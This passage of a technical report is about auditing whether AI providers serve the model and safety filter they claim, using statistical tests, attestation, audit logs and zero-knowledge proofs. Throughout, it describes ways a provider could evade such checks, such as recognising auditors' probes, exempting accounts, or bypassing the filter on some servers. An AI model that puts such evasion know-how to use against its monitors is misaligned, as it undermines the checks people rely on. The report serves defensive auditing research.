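Four of these names include a date and are supposed to refer to one fixed version. Yet two randomly chosen responses from gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 would have matching fingerprints at most 8.4% of the time. Facchini's advice to consider a new audit whenever the fingerprint changes would be unworkable for these models, because almost every check would trigger an audit.

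The code can change without a change in behaviour. OpenAI runs the same model on many servers, which can differ in hardware or serving software, so a request that reaches a different group of servers could return a new code even though the weights and the filter are the same. Many codes were in use for each name, and no single one dominated. If OpenAI had simply replaced one version with another, the old code would have given way to a new one.

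The codes carry some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 94% of the codes seen for that dated version. This fits OpenAI's statement that the alias pointed to that version at the time. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name.

An unchanged code also doesn't show that the filter is unchanged. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code covers, and changing a threshold stored in a separate service may not affect it. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

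### Testing whether the model is the same

Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether a service runs the model it claims to run. Most build on model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024. The tester has a reference, such as a copy of the model or answers collected earlier, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the reference and the service, several times each.
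2. Calculate a number for how much the two sets of answers differ.
3. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the number again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the service and the reference are the same, the real split is just another random one, so a very small p-value is unlikely. Model equality testing measures the difference by comparing answers token by token:

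difference = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

When both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the result is close to zero.

A tester can learn more from each request if the API also returns log probabilities. These show how likely the model considered each of the leading candidates for the next token, and not only which token it chose. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a prompt consisting of the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat the request, average each candidate token's log probability for the reference (a₁) and the service (a₂), and calculate

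S = average over all tokens of |a₁ − a₂|.

They average over repeated requests because the values vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed. They then compute the p-value from random splits, as before.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. The score below is the chance that a changed model looks more different from the original than an unchanged one does, so guessing would score 0.5:

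| Method | Score | Tokens sent and received per test | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |

Model equality testing reliably detected deleted weights only when half of them were deleted, while log-probability tracking could do so when fewer than one in a thousand were. Many of the changes were deliberately tiny, which favors log-probability tracking.

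At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. No provider confirmed any of them. Two did not reply, and two declined to share details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 could therefore be false alarms, even though the researchers counted only changes at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation.

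They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of these, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, showed none between June and December 2025 but returned 129 different fingerprints when Ristea and Mavroudis measured it the following spring. These results are consistent with the fingerprints changing without any effect on the model, but they don't prove it because the periods differ.

The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

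#### Allowing for authorised changes

A tester who has the model's weights can use a rank-based test instead. They generate many answers with their own copy, score every answer, and see where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. Answers that cluster near the top or bottom indicate a difference.

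Lu and colleagues designed CertClaim, published in November 2026, to avoid accusing companies that have only changed a permitted setting. The auditor runs the genuine model in every permitted configuration and records how it behaves on coding tasks. The auditor then gives the service similar tasks and combines several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which the model edits and tests code, into a p-value for each configuration. The auditor rejects the company's claim only if the evidence rules out every permitted configuration.

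The auditor accuses the company only after ruling out every permitted configuration. An honest company is using one of these, and the test for that configuration wrongly rules it out at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false accusation is at most 5%. Combining the evidence separately for each configuration also makes cheating harder. A substitute model has to match a single configuration in every respect, rather than choosing tools as the genuine model does in one configuration and writing as it does in another.

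Lu and colleagues compared CertClaim with six earlier methods in up to 18 settings, using 44 models. KBF, one of the six, looks for wrong answers that a particular model gives repeatedly:

| Method | Settings where false accusations were consistent with the 5% limit | Substitutes caught when 1% of honest services are accused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model equality testing | 1 of 18 | 11.1% |
| Rank-based test | 0 of 13 | 2.9% |
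| KBF | 12 of 18 | 63.6% |
| CertClaim | 18 of 18 | 97.0% |

CertClaim takes more work per audit than sending one letter. Each batch consists of six coding sessions, and the auditor also needs 4 to 16 batches from the genuine model for every permitted configuration. The audit also uses separate short probes. With 400 probes, the rank-based part of CertClaim detected one lightly compressed model in only 8.3% of audits, compared with 91.7% when it used 1,600. Even with 1,600, it rarely detected a model made by blending the genuine one with a small share of its predecessor.

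All these methods test which model is running, mostly with harmless prompts, so a company could weaken a separate filter and still pass them.

An outsider could adapt log-probability tracking if the company offers its filter as a separate service that returns scores, as OpenAI did with its moderation service in 2025. They could send a few fixed texts every hour and watch for shifts in the scores. But they wouldn't know whether the chatbot used the same filter and threshold, so they would also need to test the chatbot's decisions on harmful items.

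### A paired test for a filter

Suppose an auditor has kept the reference version of a filter and can see which requests the production version blocks. They send the same 2,000 harmful items to both. The counts are invented:

| | Production blocks | Production misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference blocks | 1,882 | 18 | 1,900 |
| Reference misses | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Total | 1,886 | 114 | 2,000 |

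The reference version misses 100 items (5.0%) and the production version misses 114 (5.7%), a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

To see whether this could be chance, the auditor looks only at the 22 items on which the versions disagree, since the other 1,978 can't show which version is stricter. If the two versions were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4, in either direction, is

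p = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² ≈ 0.004.

The five numbers in brackets give the number of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 items from 22. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test.

Using the same items for both versions makes the test far more sensitive. If the auditor had tested each version on a different set of 2,000 items and got the same two miss rates, the p-value would have been about 0.33. Some items are harder than others, so with separate sets the auditor couldn't tell whether the filter was weaker or the items were harder.

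The p-value doesn't show whether the change is important. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 points, so if the audit allowed an increase of up to half a point, these results wouldn't show whether production was within that limit. The auditor should also check whether the newly missed items fall mostly under one kind of harm, just as they would after a threshold change.

If the two filter versions disagreed on 11 items in each direction, the p-value would be 1, even though the filter had changed its decision on 22 items. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, therefore tracks the disagreement rate on a fixed test set. It treats a disagreement as a reason to inspect the request, not as a failure, because an update may have improved the decision. The disagreement rate does not detect changes that leave the type of outcome the same, such as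 an allowed answer that becomes more detailed.

Companies can use the same test before a release. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a review that compares the old and new versions on a frozen set of safety items, applies an exact paired test, and recommends releasing the update, blocking it or passing it to a person. The review is meant to catch negative flips, which an improved overall safety score can hide.

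An outsider without the reference version can still run a paired test by comparing the product's decisions today with those it made on the same items last month. That can reveal a change since last month, but not whether last month's filter matched the audited one.

Repeated testing needs a stricter limit on p. Someone who ran the test every week and raised an alarm whenever p fell below 0.05 would have up to a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A limit of 0.001 reduces this to about 5%, but the split of 18 to 4 would no longer raise an alarm.

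#### Testing the reference against itself

The auditor should also run the reference version twice on the same 2,000 items and compare the two runs, because a filter can give different verdicts on the same item. Rounding can vary with server load, and a reasoning model that picks its words partly at random may reach a different verdict each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this variation in language models' own refusals and found that a single test agreed with the result of repeated testing only 92.4% of the time. It recommends at least three answers per prompt. A filter that only calculates a score should be much more consistent, but the auditor has to confirm this.

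If the reference gives the same results every time it is run, noise in the reference can't explain any of the 22 disagreements with production. Noise in production still could, so production needs two runs as well.

If two runs of the reference differ on 21 items, 11 in one direction and 10 in the other, then 22 differences between the reference and production are not unusual. An 18-to-4 split in those 22 is still unusual, because random noise should go in both directions about equally.

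The auditor can't rely on the p-value of 0.004 if the reference's second run misses 17 items that the first run blocked and blocks only 5 that the first run missed. The calculation assumes that the disagreements are independent. That assumption fails if something affects a whole run, such as a busy server that pushes every score down slightly. A filter can then produce a lopsided split without any change to its configuration. The auditor can reduce this risk by sending items to the two versions in random order over the same period, instead of testing one version on Monday and the other on Friday.

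### One Gemini name through two routes

An experiment from June 2026 shows that a hidden difference can be large and that an outsider may learn little about its cause. *The name is not the model*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview both directly through Google and through OpenRouter. Both copies of each request went out at the same time, with identical instructions and settings.

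Eleven AI models from different companies graded the answers. The median grader judged 57% of the answers obtained through OpenRouter to be harmful, compared with 12% of those obtained directly from Google. All eleven ranked the routes in the same order.

A simpler automatic measure recorded 51 requests on which only the OpenRouter route complied and none on which only Google's did. Three days later, the counts were 54 and 0. It overstates the gap because it missed some of Google's harmful answers, but noise is very unlikely to explain such one-sided counts.

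In a comparison of two OpenRouter runs, 18 of the 83 requests that could be graded in both had different outcomes, 9 in each direction, as one would expect from random variation alone. OpenRouter's total on the simpler measure was 57 on both 11 and 14 June, although 36 of the 100 individual decisions had changed. Because the changes within OpenRouter balanced out, the one-sided gap between the routes is much more convincing.

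The cause remains unknown. When the author requested two routes within OpenRouter, both returned the same dated version name, but their compliance rates were about 27% and 2% on the simpler measure. Turning off Google's adjustable content filters through the official setting made no real difference to the rate on Google's own route, so those filters probably weren't responsible. The weights, hidden instructions or other settings could have differed. OpenRouter might have altered the requests before passing them on, which the author couldn't check. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone changed a safety filter, or that Google served two different models.

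One person ran the test, with one model, one router and 100 requests, so it can't show how common such gaps are. The model had unusual instructions to be as helpful as possible, and part of the gap depended on how those instructions described the conversation, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. On the 14 most dangerous requests, both routes refused nearly everything, and almost all the disagreements were on less severe requests.

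OpenRouter's rate also fell from 57% to 19% within twelve days under the same dated version name. Most dates had only one run, so the exact path of the decline is uncertain. But an auditor who tested on the first day and cited the version name would have given later readers a figure three times the later rate.

Resellers can be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official API isn't available. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test of which model was answering, and 3 more differed substantially from the official model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the test, LLMmap, wrongly failed 14.6% of honest services even in the default configuration. At that rate, one would expect 3 or 4 of 24 honest endpoints to fail, not 11.

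### Changes that tests miss

#### Rare inputs and other people's filters

A test can't reveal a filter change that affects none of its items. Even if the audited and deployed filters give the same results on 2,000 harmful items, the true disagreement rate on such items could still be about 0.15%, by the 3/n rule.

The auditor's account may also get a different filter from other customers' accounts. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several versions of its guardrails side by side. A central component decides which version handles each customer's requests, which helps with staged rollouts but makes outside testing harder. If 1% of customers have the new version, an auditor with one account has a 1% chance of testing it. With 20 accounts the chance is about 18%, and a 95% chance requires about 300 accounts.

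Sending more requests from one account doesn't help if the platform routes them all to the same version of the filter. If the platform instead chose a version separately for each request and used the new one 1% of the time, about 20 of 2,000 requests would reach the new version, but the auditor might not know which.

#### Filters hidden behind refusals

An ordinary user often can't tell a block by the filter from a refusal by the model, so a large change in the filter can go unnoticed if the model refuses reliably.

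Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests. The filter blocks 900, and the model refuses 98 of the other 100, so the auditor gets 2 harmful answers. The company then weakens the filter so that it blocks only 800 of the same requests. The model refuses 196 of the remaining 200, and the auditor gets 4 harmful answers. The filter's miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the auditor sees only 2 more harmful answers. If the original 2 requests still get harmful answers, only two requests have different outcomes in the two runs, and the paired test gives a p-value of 0.5.

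The users in this example are almost as well protected as before. But the filter exists for cases where the model fails to refuse, and anyone who got the model to comply would now face a much weaker second defence.

The form of the response sometimes reveals the filter. In the Gemini experiment, Google's system blocked one request about a biological weapon without returning any answer from the model, while the model accessed through OpenRouter wrote its own refusal. A tester can count blocks separately from refusals if the company uses distinct error messages. Detection is harder when the system steers the user towards something safe instead of blocking or refusing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* also tested for this kind of response, which someone who counts only refusals would record as a miss.

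Some companies offer testing endpoints that show the filter's decisions. An auditor can partly check that such an endpoint matches the public product by sending the same items through both and comparing the final outcomes.

#### Providers who recognise the auditor

A dishonest company can treat requests differently when it recognises them as an auditor's, and some tests are very easy to recognise. For example, an auditor may ask a model, hour after hour, to respond to the letter "x" with a single token, which few ordinary customers do. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that special treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage the company's reputation if discovered. A company can also obstruct a test unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made single-token requests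 impossible there.

Lu and colleagues measured how much detection drops when a provider recognises the audit's probes. CertClaim normally caught two close copies of a model every time, one of them compressed to 4 bits. When they simulated a provider that recognised half of the short probes and answered them with the genuine model, the detection rates fell to 15% and 10%. More obvious substitutes were still caught, because the coding sessions exposed them without the probes.

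An auditor is easier to notice when testing a filter than when testing a coding model, because two thousand harmful requests from one account look exactly like misuse. An honest company's abuse monitoring may therefore close the account or move it to a stricter filter halfway through the test. If the company exempts the account, the auditor is no longer testing what ordinary users get. The auditor can spread the harmful requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, and Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest varying locations and patterns of use. These measures make the test slower and more expensive.

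Outside testing may also break the company's rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. Cohere, which had the second-highest total on their scorecard, prohibits it explicitly. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers, who might have to publish their methods and notify the company within a fixed period. If they had to notify the company before testing, however, it would know when to expect them.

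A safe harbour would protect the auditor from being sued or banned, but it wouldn't stop a company from recognising the test. If a company does recognise it, auditors need evidence from the servers, such as attestation.

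## Can a provider prove which filter is running?

A company can show auditors which filter its servers run by keeping signed records of what it deploys, having the server's hardware report what it has loaded, or producing a mathematical proof of the filter's calculation. Each method requires less trust in the company than the one before, but costs more.

### Signed manifests and audit trails

A manifest is a list of everything in a release, usually with a hash for each file. A filter's manifest has to cover its whole configuration, because any missing entry leaves room for an unnoticed change:

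| Entry | What it records | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of each classifier's file | A retrained or compressed classifier |
| Code | Hash of the built program, with compiler and library versions | A new fault in the serving software |
| Thresholds | The value for each kind of harm | A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Policy text | Hash of the exact wording | A deleted section on biological weapons |
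| Preprocessing | Tokeniser, length limit and which end of a long text to cut | Checking only the start of a conversation |
| Precision and hardware | Number format and permitted chips | A move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers |
| Routing | Which products, regions and accounts use the filter | An exemption for some customers |
| Timeouts | What happens when the filter gives no verdict | Letting unchecked answers through |

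A hash of the weights covers only the first row, so it wouldn't change if the company raised a threshold or deleted part of the policy. The company can instead hash and sign the whole manifest. The signature means the company can't later deny having issued the manifest, and the auditor quotes the hash in the report.

The manifest identifies a configuration but doesn't show where it is running. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a log that links configurations to deployments. For each deployment, the company records which approved configuration went live, where and when, and who authorised it. Later entries record staged rollouts, settings changes, rollbacks and any waivers of the usual checks. An auditor can then work out which threshold the log records for a given product on a given day.

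To make tampering visible, the logging software calculates each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

hₖ = H(entryₖ, hₖ₋₁).

If someone edits entry 50 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, its hash changes, and so do the 950 after it. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. However, a company that controls the whole log could edit the entry and recalculate every hash that follows. To rule this out, the company needs to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party, such as a timestamping service. It then can't secretly change any entry made before the latest deposit.

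The paper's prototype of such a log needs only small additions to existing training and serving software. But a log contains only what the company puts in it, so if an engineer changes a threshold directly on a server without creating an entry, every hash in the chain will still be correct.

Even an accurate log can omit something that influenced a decision. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeLedger*, studied systems that send a question to a small model first and to a larger one if necessary. Two runs can have the same answer, cost and number of calls even if, in one of them, the routing software secretly read information it shouldn't have seen. They replayed each decision with only that information changed and checked whether the routing changed. Combined with checks on the log, this caught 99.8% of the unlogged reads they had planted and raised no false alarms on clean runs.

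An auditor could test a filter's routing in the same way by replaying a request with only the account name changed. If the request goes to a different filter, the routing depends on who is asking. This test requires access to the real routing software. Hu and colleagues also assume that the recorder is honest.

Logs are still the best evidence available to most companies. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the technology company noze, describes the log as the level of proof available in production today. Companies may have to turn logging on themselves, since Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, doesn't record customers' model calls by default.

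### Attestation by the hardware

With attestation, the auditor doesn't have to rely on records kept by the company's staff. The filter runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that other software can't read or alter, even if the machine's owner controls that software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the general procedure. For a filter, it would work like this:

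1. The auditor builds the filter's program from the source code they reviewed and calculates the hash that the hardware should report. This hash is known as the measurement.
2. The company starts the program on its server, and the hardware calculates the measurement for itself as the program loads.
3. The auditor sends the server a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor puts the measurement and the random number in a report and signs it with a key that the company can't extract.
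5. The auditor checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, checks the random number, and compares the measurement with the one from step 1.

Step 1 requires a reproducible build, which Huawei's engineers struggled for years to provide. The auditor also needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements. With an old list, the auditor would reject a server that had just received an urgent patch and might accept one running a version they no longer approve.

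The measurement covers only what the server loads at startup. If the filter fetches its threshold from a database later, the provider can change the threshold without changing the measurement. Engineers can prevent this by building the threshold into the program. Alternatively, the program can hash every setting it reads and include those hashes in the signed report.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach for language models. Its signed report on a single answer includes hashes of the question, model, tokeniser and answer, along with a report from the GPU. It has no entry for a threshold or policy text, so a version for filters would have to add both.

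The auditor can allow more than one configuration. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe "property attestation", in which a trusted authority publishes all the measurements that have a required property and the verifier accepts any of them. An auditor who had approved a company's declared range of 48 configurations could publish their 48 measurements, and the company could switch freely between those configurations.

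#### A receipt for each answer

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied attestation directly to a safety filter in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put an open-source filter inside a small wrapper program that every request and answer had to pass through. The hardware measured the wrapper and filter before the wrapper loaded the developer's private AI agent. The user could get a signed report with an answer, containing the measurement and a hash of the request and answer. Anyone with the public code can use the report to check that this filter handled this exchange.

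The researchers then tested the check by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the receipt 100 times and the answer 100 times. The check detected every change. Running in protected hardware made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Creating a receipt took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5.

The experiment also shows that a receipt can prove less than it seems to. In one test the filter was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that ran outside the protected hardware. The wrapper sent each text to it through OpenRouter, the service through which one Gemini model behaved very differently from Google's own version. The receipt therefore proved that the audited code had requested Llama Guard 3, but not which weights produced the response. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside service.

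A valid receipt also doesn't mean that the answer is safe. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe items in these tests, so the rest could have passed with valid receipts. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety.

#### Tying the receipt to an audit

A user who gets a receipt still has to find out how well that filter performed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds the audit result to the receipt. The auditor sends encrypted test items to a protected machine and the company sends its encrypted model, so neither sees the other's files. The machine runs the tests, signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test items to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

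When the company deploys the model, another protected machine looks up the statement and starts only if the model's hash matches. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. Used on a filter, this scheme would keep the auditor's harmful test items secret from engineers who might otherwise tune the filter to them.

The design also lets a company audit a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one. A protected machine compresses the model and certifies that the compressed version came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues treat this as support for using the compressed version's audit as an approximation of the full model's. That argument is weak when the model is a filter, because compression can change its miss rate. The auditor would still need to compare the two versions on harmful items.

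Apple runs a public log of this kind for its Private Cloud Compute service, which since 2024 has handled AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple lists the measurement of every production release in a log that it can add to but not edit, and it publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. Apple could still list a bad release, but it couldn't give the auditor one release and users another without listing both. A filter company could log the hashes of its manifests in the same way, and auditors could mark the ones they had tested.

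#### What protected hardware costs

Published costs vary enormously, mostly because some of the experiments used ordinary processors instead of GPUs:

| Experiment | Compared with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU, 64 requests at once | The same GPU without protection | 2.9% lower throughput |
| The same, one request at a time | The same GPU without protection | 15.4% lower throughput |
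| PAL\*M on an H100, common operations | A machine that is already protected | Under 11% more time |
| Proof-of-guardrail, machine hire | A much smaller unprotected machine | 18.5 times the price |
| Attestable Audits, price per token | The same work on unprotected processors | 2.2 times the price |
| Attestable Audits, price per token | An unprotected GPU | 48 times the price |

The first two rows come from *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). They are the most relevant to filters because many guard models are about that size and a busy company handles many requests at once. A company that needed 580 chips to filter a billion requests a day would need about 17 more if its filter slowed by 2.9%. The last row shows a far larger slowdown than attestation has to cause. In that experiment, the protected machine produced fewer than two tokens a second and the GPU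 produced 202.

Filters that read the main model's activations, like some of GPT-5.6's, are harder to attest because the protected hardware must also cover the model's servers. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues reported that the technology did not support several GPUs working together, which the largest models need. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation needs the company's cooperation, so an auditor can't impose it from outside.

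### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The company first publishes a commitment to the filter's weights, a short string, much like a hash, that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each verdict, it produces a proof that the committed weights gave this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the calculation.

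The method works because a neural network's calculation is a long series of additions, multiplications and table look-ups. If the company changes the result, at least one of these steps must be wrong. The proof combines all the steps into a few equations that a correct calculation satisfies. These equations depend on random numbers the company can't choose, so an incorrect calculation has a negligible chance of satisfying them. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

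As recently as September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to monitor how companies run AI models, found that none of four vendors offered such proofs. It put the method in the category "Requires R&D" because of the cost for the largest models. Two months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for models of that kind. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, published another fast system the same month and compared the two. The older results below come from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which timed proofs for small language models:

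| System | Model | Work proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| zkCNN | Image classifier, 15 million parameters | One image | 88 s |
| zkPyTorch | Image classifier of the same design | One image | 2.2 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 s |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | One token | 150 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
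| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s |

The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, while Sable and FlashProve each used one GPU. FlashProve's model also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than its total size suggests.

Proofs still take far longer than the calculation. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

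#### Are small filters feasible sooner?

A filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and its verdict is short. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", but not for a long reply. If the company uses a threshold other than 0.5, the proof must also cover the score and its comparison with the threshold.

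According to Solberg's figures, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. A filter with 1 billion parameters reading 500 tokens does about 1/260 of that work. If time and cost fell in proportion, a proof for the filter would take roughly 0.35 seconds and cost roughly 0.024 cents. FlashProve's speed implies about 0.3 seconds.

At that price, a company handling a billion requests a day would pay roughly $240,000 a day to prove every verdict. But an auditor could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. The company would first have to commit to all its verdicts, so that it couldn't change them after learning which ones the auditor picked. If 0.1% of the verdicts came from a different filter, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and 3,000 proofs would cost less than a dollar. The sample would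 probably miss a substitution that affected only a few rare requests.

These estimates may be much too low, because some overhead doesn't shrink with the model. *NanoZK* (2026) found that proving one part of a network took about 6.3 seconds at every width tested, because small models left some of the reserved space empty. DeepProve took 104 seconds for a model with only 124 million parameters. Nobody in these studies timed a safety filter with Sable or FlashProve, so that test would be worth running.

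Proofs for a separate small filter may well become practical before proofs for a large chatbot. This advantage disappears if the filter reads the main model's activations, because the company would then have to prove the main model's calculation too.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster alternative to a full proof, with a weaker guarantee. The company commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, and the verifier checks only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. A single check can miss an error elsewhere in the network, and the company has to reveal the weights along the path.

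#### What the proof covers

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs for language models cover only one run of the model's main calculation, not the rest of the service. For a filter, that could leave out the preprocessing, the threshold and the routing. If the filter is a reasoning model, it reads the policy as part of its input, so a proof that the right weights produced "safe" is worth little unless the verifier also knows that the input contained the audited policy.

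The company also has to run the version of the filter that works with the proof system. Sable and FlashProve both replace decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results each time. This changes the model. With Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the most likely next token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within two percentage points of the originals. An auditor should therefore test the whole-number version, because otherwise the proof would cover a filter that nobody had audited.

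*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this problem by proving results from ordinary serving software without revealing hidden prompts. However, generating the proofs is slow. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, though checking it took only about 10 milliseconds.

Finally, the software that creates or checks a proof can have bugs. FlashProve used the proof checker Lean to verify the protocol's security, but it only tested the programs that carry out the protocol rather than verifying them.

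### Did every answer pass through the filter?

A company can prove that the right filter is running even if some traffic bypasses it. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, and ten of them serve a large customer without a filter. It could give the auditor 990 valid attestation reports and not mention the other ten servers. Similarly, a proof that the filter handled one request correctly doesn't show how the next request was handled.

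Each answer therefore needs its own receipt. The receipt has to include a hash of the request and the answer, or the company could attach a receipt for a harmless conversation to a harmful one. It also has to show that the system acted on the filter's verdict. If the filter and the answering system are separate, the system can still send an answer that the filter correctly marked "unsafe". Jin and colleagues prevent this by routing every answer through the measured wrapper, so only the audited code can release it.

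A filter whose wording is partly random creates another loophole, because the company could run it several times and keep the receipt from a run that returned "safe". In Sable, the random choices depend on a number the user supplies, so the company can't keep trying different random choices.

Users can't check receipts by hand, so their software has to do it and reject any answer without one, much as Apple's devices refuse to send data to an unlisted server. If the company issues receipts only on request, it could run the filter only for people who ask. The software should therefore require a receipt with every answer, even if it checks only a few.

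Receipts for every answer need not be slow. Jin and colleagues' figure of 98 milliseconds is for a full hardware report. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a setup where the hardware attests once to a signing key held inside the protected environment, and the filter then signs each answer with that key. An ordinary digital signature takes well under a millisecond.

A company could also make it harder to run the model without the filter. noze describes a scheme that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published in June 2025, in which a server receives decryption keys only if its measurements match approved values. Anthropic called it an early sketch. If a company kept the main model's weights encrypted and released the key only to servers with the approved filter, a server without that filter couldn't run the model. But the company that trained the model must once have had an unencrypted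 copy, and the auditor can't prove that the company deleted all such copies.

### Can the auditor trust the hardware maker?

Cai and colleagues note that attestation replaces trust in the AI company with trust in the hardware manufacturer. This is an improvement when the two are unrelated, because a chip maker has little reason to help one customer deceive an auditor. The improvement is smaller when one company designs the chips, runs the servers and provides the AI service, as Apple does. Ristea and Mavroudis say attestation gives no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation system.

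The company under audit may also have physical access to the machines. Schnabl and colleagues argue that encrypted memory keeps physical attackers out, but Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. According to noze, NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks for its H100 chip. A cautious reading is that attestation protects well against mistakes and ordinary dishonesty, but less well against an owner willing to tamper with the hardware.

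An auditor can reduce the risk by requiring the filter to run in another company's data centre, where the AI company's staff can't touch the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the test items. Researchers have found flaws in this kind of hardware before, and makers respond with updates. The measurement also covers the firmware, so an auditor can reject servers that haven't installed the updates.

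### What if two machines give different answers?

An auditor who has a copy of the filter cannot reliably check a receipt by repeating the calculation, because the numerical results can differ. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, with all deliberate randomness switched off. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

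Attestation identifies the software without comparing its outputs, but two servers with the same measurement can still disagree about borderline messages. The auditor should therefore test the filter on the same kind of protected server that users will reach, and report how much its decisions vary between runs. Whole-number arithmetic removes this variation because the same input gives the same result on any machine.

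### Can the company keep the filter secret?

Jin and colleagues' receipts work only for open-source filters, because the user has to calculate the expected measurement from the code. They admit that open code also lets a dishonest developer study the filter for weaknesses. A company with a private filter could let an auditor inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the approved measurement. Users would then rely on the auditor for what the measurement means, but they could still check that their own answers came from the approved version.

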